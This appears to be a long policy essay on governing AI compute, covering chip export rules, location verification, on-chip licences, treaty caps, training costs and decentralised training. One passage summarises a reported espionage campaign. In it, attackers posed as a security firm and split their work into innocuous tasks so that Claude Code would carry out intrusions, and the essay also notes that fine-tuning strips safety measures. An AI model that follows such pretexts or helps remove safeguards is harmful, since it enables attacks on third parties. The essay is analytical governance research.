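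Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or 95 servers of eight chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also cross it. To see what this much hardware can do, take 750 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each, assume that they achieve 40 percent of their peak, and run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

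750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about eight times the training compute of GPT-3 and twice that of Trinity Large, but a fifteenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The same chips would take more than a year to reach the EU threshold and over ten years to reach the Californian one. A company could halve those times by training entirely with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast. Even so, the export threshold covers far smaller projects than the training laws do.

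A company that sells chips to a data centre must find out whom the data centre serves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it must also check who owns and controls those customers, and whether they are acting as intermediaries. For example, the seller may need a licence if a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before delivery.

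Data centre operators have duties even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that starts to provide covered access later needs a licence for the change of use, and an operator that was already providing it has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt. It also explains that the bureau adds up the access that all covered companies receive at one site. A hundred Chinese start-ups with eight H100s each would together put a data centre over the limit.

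The bureau counts "linked" data centres as one when they pool their work, so a customer can't lawfully avoid oversight by splitting a training run among several buildings. But each operator sees only its own site. If a customer used different subsidiaries and didn't disclose that the sites were connected, the links might be visible only to someone who could compare all the operators' records.

The licence requirement depends on the user's nationality and takes little account of danger. A Chinese manufacturer of medical scanners that wants 800 H100s in Kuala Lumpur for a diagnostic model triggers it. A doomsday sect with a company in Switzerland could rent the same machines for a biological weapons project without triggering it, although other laws would forbid the project. The content of the work matters for one exemption, which covers computing used only to recommend products, services or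 content to users. Officials may also consider the content of the work when they review a licence. The rule therefore does very little to protect against small malicious groups, but governments could adapt its method by requiring the same two layers of customer checks for anyone who rents a large number of chips.

The licence requirement also does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that chips there have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents them falls outside the rule's text. The bureau may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law. The bureau now also maintains that its 2023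 rule always required a licence when a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told companies that disagreed to report themselves.

The strictness of a licence requirement depends on the officials who apply it. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted deliveries of its H200 chips to China. The government approved these sales and then restricted the rental of 758 H100s abroad, so it is not following one consistent judgement of the risk. According to the bureau's announcement, the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the Commerce Department had not wanted it.

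The November rule formally abolished the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to chip exports worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the parameters. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. Its replacement has a lower limit but applies it to fewer customers, and drops the control on parameters.

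Under the new rule, suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions that differ by country. For the first five, companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Separately, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

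### Registers and location checks

All these rules depend on chips staying where the seller sent them, but many end up elsewhere. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries as beyond dispute, though nobody knows how many have been diverted. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

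Ansari rated 20 methods of controlling compute by how close they are to use. Seven of them show the general pattern:

| Method | What the authority gains | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Knowledge of who uses how many chips, and when | In use | Each record covers one provider |
| On-site inspection | Direct sight of the hardware | Ready | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
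| Chip register | Knowledge of who holds each chip | Needs engineering | Depends on identifiers that are hard to fake |
| Location check by software | Evidence that a chip is near an approved site | Needs engineering | A determined smuggler may find a way to fake the reply |
| Metering on the chip | A count of the operations performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Licence on the chip | The ability to slow or stop a chip remotely | Needs research | Other states may reject a foreign off-switch |
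| Start switch shared by several parties | A veto over large training runs | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

Most methods that would let an authority monitor training runs are nearly ready for use, but technical methods for blocking a run are years away.

Knowing where a chip is located is of little use unless somebody also knows where it ought to be, so a register comes first. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security could use its existing powers to require sellers and owners to report exports and changes of ownership. CSET likewise recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This technical need can lead towards centralisation, because a register that loses track of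 a chip at its second sale would do little against smuggling.

The most promising location check measures how quickly a chip can reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip therefore satisfies

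d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out Shanghai. Ruling out China from a server in Hanoi is harder, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away and the reply would have to arrive in about a millisecond. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since busy networks also cause delays, and the method never gives an exact position. Satellite positioning would be less suitable because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, its signals do not penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

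The calculation can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. If a smuggler could extract the key, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place while the chip was in China. Ansari regards such large-scale faking as a theoretical concern for now.

Estimates of the cost of location verification vary with what they include. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a purely software-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It favours timed messages from a central system, with inspectors following up suspicious results, and the inspectors presumably account for some of the difference. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects the method to give investigators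 leads and raise smugglers' costs, which falls well short of guaranteeing that no chip goes missing.

The proposed Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a security mechanism that can show whether they have been illegally diverted. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

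The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. If it passes, it could settle some of the doubt about the legal basis for the November rule.

The March text requires a security mechanism but does not settle how good it must be. Periodic audits at the customer's site would be enough, and the department could choose them over timed messages. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and argues for random or very short-notice visits like those in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and the department could address it in its regulations without a change to the bill.

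The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account.

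Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than either statement. It already had a program called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves and which reports each chip's location, among other things. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026 Nvidia made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, and at the end of the month it announced that all specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI puts at 16 million H100-equivalents.

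A seller that monitors its own customers has a conflict of interest, because finding smuggling embarrasses it and may lose it business. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, had been under investigation for more than a year on suspicion of diverting chips, which it denies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks.

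### Licences inside the chip

A location check can show the authority that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Some engineers propose chips that would work only with a valid licence. Petrie's design, which Ansari describes, spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a circuit that the chip needs and has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. The authority can top up the allowance with a signed message. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts off its circuit and the chip stops working properly.

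The hardware for this would be small. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. In another scheme, a chip whose licence expired would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. The allowance could also enforce a cap, if the authority agreed to license only a limited number of operations.

The hard part of monitoring compute on the chip itself is preventing tampering. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record how many operations they perform, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and anyone who can alter the chip's low-level software may be able to tamper with them. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that destroys the processor's secret keys if someone breaks in. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor,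 and nobody has published a measurement of how much that would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in 2026 would therefore produce results between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes the idea practical, might weaken over the same period. Chips without the mechanisms would also remain in use for years.

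Many governments would refuse to build their economies on chips that a foreign authority can switch off. Dividing control among several countries might reassure them, but so far this is a concept without a detailed design. The Chip Security Act avoids the dispute because it may not be read as requiring a "kill switch" or any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, according to language quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip either.

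### Caps and bans

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a worldwide cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The paper contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do so safely, while leaving present uses of AI available.

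The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model. This limit matters because developers have already published the parameters of models trained with compute well above the main limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

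These limits are very low by current standards. The main limit is about a thirty-eighth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, and Trinity Large would exceed it. The 750 H100s in the export-rule calculation could reach it in 39 days. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and would cost between $160,000 and $640,000 at the chip prices Asterisk gave in 2023. Many universities and modest-sized companies own that much hardware, so the treaty would apply to many organisations besides the frontier developers.

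At 40 percent of their peak, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. An unmonitored cluster at the 16-chip limit could therefore carry out some undeclared training, but it could not reach the ban in a useful time unless several owners pooled their machines or somebody found a much more efficient method.

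The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues depends less on future hardware than other proposals of this kind. The "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which Ansari discusses, relies on chips with built-in limits and licences. The treaty would gather chips into declared buildings where inspectors could check them, and Ansari rates inspections as ready now. Governments would still have to find undeclared chips, including those that smugglers have already hidden. Vitalik Buterin's soft pause, a temporary cut in the world's available compute, would also need a way to reach most of the hardware.

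Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could undermine it. A fixed cap on compute would gradually stop working if researchers learned to get the same capability from less compute. The treaty would therefore take the much more intrusive step of prohibiting research that advances towards human-level general-purpose AI or makes violations harder to detect. A hardware register cannot enforce this ban, which would require monitoring researchers and their ideas. Sastry and colleagues considered these much harder to govern than chips.

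## Whether small or malicious actors need large training runs

The third premise in the case for central oversight is that building a dangerous model takes more compute than a small group can gather unnoticed. This could be false if the required compute became cheap enough for such a group to rent, or if the group got hold of a capable model without training one.

### What ten million dollars buys

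An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 40 percent of that, an hour of its time yields

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 in mid-October 2026 was $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for the median advertised offer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from many cloud companies with surveys of contracts. That index stands at $2.82. $10 million pays for 3.65 million hours at $2.74, or about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and for about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP at $3.53.

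The same price gives a rough cost for some of the runs and legal limits already discussed:

| Run or limit | FLOP | H100-hours | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 220,000 | $0.6 million |
| Ban in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.9 million |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | $72 million |
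| Californian and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million |

$10 million would pay for about half of a training run at the European threshold and a twentieth of one at the American thresholds. These cost estimates cover one successful run and exclude staff, data and the failed experiments that come first. A group without experienced engineers would have many failures.

Frontier runs are much larger, but their size is uncertain. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that leading developers were reluctant to disclose how much compute they used. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If frontier training compute has doubled every six months since then, the rate Ansari reports, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. On that extrapolation,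 $10 million would buy roughly 0.3 percent of the compute for a frontier run.

The smaller run would need about 1,500 H100s to use 3.65 million chip-hours in 100 days, roughly twice the number that triggers the November export rule for Chinese customers. A single cloud company would notice a customer of that size. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the customer would only just trigger a warning set at half the European threshold, and could avoid it by using two providers. The third premise therefore holds for a $10 million buyer only if someone is required to monitor compute use and can add up a customer's use across providers.

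A small group would also have to find the chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, chips for rent on demand were sold out in early 2026, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. The shortage apparently continued. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of chips from the H100's generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Such scarcity keeps out small actors without regulation, but it could end when demand next falls. SemiAnalysis' price index fell from an average of $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 two years later.

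Criminals might steal computing time instead of renting it, as they already do when they infect home computers with software that mines cryptocurrency. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim doubts that large-scale theft would go unnoticed, because data centres try to keep their machines busy, perhaps 80 percent of the time or more, and a hidden job would soon displace a paying customer's work. Thieves who used only a fifth of each machine would be harder to catch, but they would need five times as many machines.

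### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. If it takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

A tenfold fall therefore takes ln 10 ÷ ln g years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with chips and rents held constant:

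| g | Years for a tenfold fall | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until one H100 could do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3 |

A single H100 stands here for what a determined hobbyist might own. If g is 1.7, a threshold of 10^26 keeps its meaning for several years, and lawmakers can revise it at leisure. If g is 6, it could be badly out of date before a legislature has finished amending it. (The last row is a deliberately extreme case.)

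Estimates of g vary considerably. Pilz and colleagues cite two for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 percent in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 per year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the data to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 per year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 per year. Their 95 percent range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to factors between 5.3 and 1.8 per year.

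Comparisons based on test scores can give higher figures. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from the autumn of 2024, points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release there were models with 8 billion parameters that matched it on key benchmarks. If such a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, its training took

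6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the requirement fell at least fourteenfold in a year and a half, or nearly sixfold per year. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the requirement fell about ninefold per year.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measure. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is hard to improve without making a better model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so a developer can raise a model's score by choosing training material that resembles them. A small model may then match GPT-4 on a benchmark but do worse on unfamiliar tasks. It may also have learned from text that a larger model wrote, in which case the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute someone else used for the larger one.

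Other figures track the dollar cost of training, which reflects both better methods and cheaper hardware. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold per year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years, a factor of 1.4 per year. Dividing 3.8 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 2.7 per year for better methods, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. For renters, however, hardware became more expensive in early 2026, when the price of renting an H100 rose each month.

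A factor of about 3 seems a reasonable guess for general ability. An official worried about one dangerous skill should probably assume a faster rate, since an attacker does not need a model that is good at everything.

Lawmakers who raise a threshold to spare start-ups therefore exempt models as capable as those the law once covered, as Hyperdimensional points out. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to spare small companies by covering a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, that much compute costs $190 million, so the cost condition would exclude no model above the compute threshold. It would exclude some if the rent fell below about $1.44. The condition would then protect small companies automatically, but the law would not cover a dangerous model that cost less than $100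 million to train.

### Who gets a capability first

The same progress that lets small actors catch up also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the *access effect*, which reduces the investment needed for a given level of performance over time, from the *performance effect*, which increases the performance that a given investment buys.

Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b operations at the current efficiency of hardware, and those operations produce a model of performance p at the current efficiency of algorithms:

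b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions rise over time, the i needed for a given p falls (the access effect) and the p achieved with a given i rises (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability first appears in a $1 billion training run and the cost of reproducing it falls fourfold each year. A company with $10 million can reproduce it after 3.3 years, and an individual with $100,000 after 6.6 years. By then, a developer still spending $1 billion can do a training run that would have cost $10 trillion at the start. It has probably also discovered several more capabilities, which the others will reach later.

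This explains why control of compute can be useful but temporary. An authority that supervises the largest runs will usually be watching when a dangerous capability first appears, and can warn others before it spreads, but it cannot permanently confine the capability to those runs. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

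A pause at the frontier would not stop the access effect either. Suppose every leading developer stopped today, but training methods kept improving, so that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of g each year. A group with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would catch up in ln 100 ÷ ln g years, which is 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6. For this reason, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also bans research that would improve training methods.

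In practice, leaders do better than this simple model predicts because they increase their spending. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4. Several large companies also have their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than their customers can. Heim thinks the secrecy and the spending might keep compute governance effective for a few more years.

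The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer laboratory can hardly do better than a student. Some kinds of harm may have a similar ceiling. If a model is already good enough to guide a particular attack, the attack can succeed even if a much better model exists elsewhere.

Some dangerous capabilities might first appear outside frontier models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, or 69 hours on one H100, which would cost $190 at October's price. AlphaFold is a useful scientific tool, but similar programs for designing proteins could help someone develop a biological weapon. Even the special threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times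 too high to cover a training run of this size. The third premise is therefore false for specialised biological models, although Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### Using a model that somebody else trained

Training a model is the hardest way for a small actor to get one. The actor could instead download an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back once it is published. Developers add most of their safety measures through fine-tuning, so a user can remove them with more fine-tuning.

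This takes very little compute. Take the largest Llama 3 model and 100 million tokens of new material, about as much text as a thousand books:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This further training would take 170 H100-hours and cost less than $500, compared with $72 million for the original training. The model's parameters fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of on-chip memory in a server with eight H100s, but a group could rent several servers for a day without attracting attention. The treaty's special limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is about 400 times what this job needs.

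The danger from downloaded models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the gap was about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The later figure predates the models of 2026, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models for the reasons already given. Either gap is still much shorter than the years a group with $10 million would need to reproduce a frontier model alone. Anyone who wants a nearly up-to-date model would therefore do better to wait for a rich company to publish one.

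A malicious user can also rent access to a closed model and deceive its provider. Anthropic described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's programming tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

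GTG-1002 is an imperfect example of a small actor, since a state that sponsors hackers could pay for a training run. The harm was espionage, which falls far short of the mass harm in the first premise, and the account comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The case still shows that an attacker can use a frontier model without any training compute. A register of chips would have recorded nothing unusual, because the chips belonged to a lawful provider and were being used in the ordinary way. Anthropic was able to stop the campaign because it could see how its customers used the model and close their accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded copy.

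Access of this kind is also getting cheaper while training gets more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that during 2026 the price of renting chips rose while the price of tokens, the unit in which providers charge for answers, fell. Kress put the fall in token prices since May at nearly 60 percent, according to Observer. More efficient models and chips, which produce more tokens per hour, would explain how both trends can continue. Together they make building a model less attractive to a small actor and using somebody else's more attractive.

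Stealing a model is harder, but the thief can then use it without a provider watching. Those 810 gigabytes fit on an ordinary portable drive. Pilz and colleagues think that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups might all attempt such a theft. An imitator can get part of the same benefit by distilling a hosted model into a smaller one. The copy is usually weaker, but it takes much less compute to train because the owner of the original has already done the large training run. The provider is more likely to notice the unusual pattern of questions than a chip inspector is to notice the training.

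All these routes begin with a large run that somebody else carried out. Advocates of oversight can therefore still defend a narrower version of the third premise, that a powerful general-purpose model needs a large run by someone, even if the person who misuses it owns no chips. This version is fairly secure, and it supports supervising a few large developers, including how well they guard their models and what they publish. It gives much less support to checks on everyone who rents a thousand chips. National oversight also depends on foreign developers, because parameters published in one country are available in every other.

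### More computing for each answer

Since the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have also improved answers by letting a model work longer on each question. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies. According to Hyperdimensional, SB 1047 would probably not have covered either o1 model available at the time, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

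The arithmetic from training shows how much this could help a small actor. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from one takes 6N. A model therefore has to write three tokens for every token it learned from before its use has taken as much compute as its training. For the largest Llama 3 model that is about 47 trillion tokens. A group with a downloaded copy could have it write a billion tokens for

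2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

This costs about $1,500 if the chips again reach 40 percent of their peak. They usually reach a lower share when generating text, so the true cost might be several times that, but a small group could still afford it.

Running a model for longer helps most when the user can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and three hundred give a 95 percent chance. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run every attempt and keep the one that works, but growing a virus takes days in a laboratory for each attempt, so a large supply of untested suggestions helps much less. Cheap inference therefore weakens the third premise more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

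An authority could also monitor the chips used to run models. An attack carried out by thousands of copies of a model needs chips for as long as it lasts, whereas training happens once. Pilz and colleagues point out that control of large clusters would let governments interrupt harmful deployment as well as observe training. This would be useful against an attack on that scale, but a group running one copy of an open model on two rented servers would be hard to tell apart from a small business.

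### The defenders' head start

Heim hopes that defenders can keep better AI than criminals, which depends on defenders getting each new capability first. A developer whose new model can find flaws in software could use it to repair widely used programs before weaker models can find the same flaws. In the interview, Heim adds that most people do not want to attack anyone, and that the few who do would have to get past defences built with more capable systems. Even if models stopped improving, a large developer could run far more copies than its opponents.

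Pilz and colleagues describe several limits on using the most advanced models to defend against less advanced ones. Leading developers have the largest lead over individuals and a much smaller one over states or careless companies. They may not build defences unless governments pay for them. A defensive system may need access to sensitive networks, or even to private messages, which many people would reasonably refuse. And if the most advanced models are hard to control, using them for defence adds a new danger.

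The defence also has to be ready before the capability spreads. A three-month lead is valuable against cyberattacks because software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, although many customers install the fix late. Three months is far too short for disease. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A model that could help design a new pathogen would require a lead of years, and the open-weight gap does not provide one unless developers keep such models closed and prevent their theft.

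## Decentralised training and the visibility of large runs

The fourth premise in the case for central oversight is that an authority can detect, count and withhold compute. Compute is easiest to detect when thousands of chips sit in one building that draws as much power as a town. If developers could train powerful models on chips spread across many sites, an overseer would have no such building to look for.

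*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run across locations. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent participants contribute machines over the internet, and in its pure form nobody is in charge. Journalists and specialists often call both "decentralised", but they pose different problems for an overseer, because a decentralised run may have neither the responsible company nor the large buildings that a distributed run still has.

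### Why training normally needs one site

The simplest way to split a training run across machines is to give each one a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. After every batch, the machines combine the changes each has calculated, which keeps the copies identical. Each machine must therefore send and receive a set of numbers as large as the model hundreds of thousands of times. This is practical inside a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

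Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, training takes about 235,000 updates. If each parameter's change is a 32-bit number that has to travel both out and back, one update takes

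2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10^7) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or 8.3 days. All the updates together would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

Engineers reduce this traffic in two main ways. The first is to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants average their accumulated changes. The researchers found only a small loss of quality. Cutting the traffic 500-fold would reduce the 5,300 years to about 11.

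The other way is to compress each message. Rounding every number from 32 bits to 4 makes the message an eighth as long, which would reduce the 11 years to about 16 months. Participants can also send only the largest changes and store the rest to add to a later message, so most of the information arrives eventually.

Less communication makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight reduces model quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that relationship held for 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model. Spreading a run across many sites therefore makes it harder to detect but increases the number of chips it needs.

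A different approach splits the model itself, with each machine holding a few layers and passing intermediate results to the next. This lets people contribute graphics cards that have too little memory for a whole model. It also suits large models fairly well, because widening a model's layers increases computation with the square of the width but traffic only in proportion to it. The machines therefore spend relatively less time waiting for messages.

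### Several sites under one owner

Large companies already train across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and few places can supply that much.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites would have to synchronise about every five seconds over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. This network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

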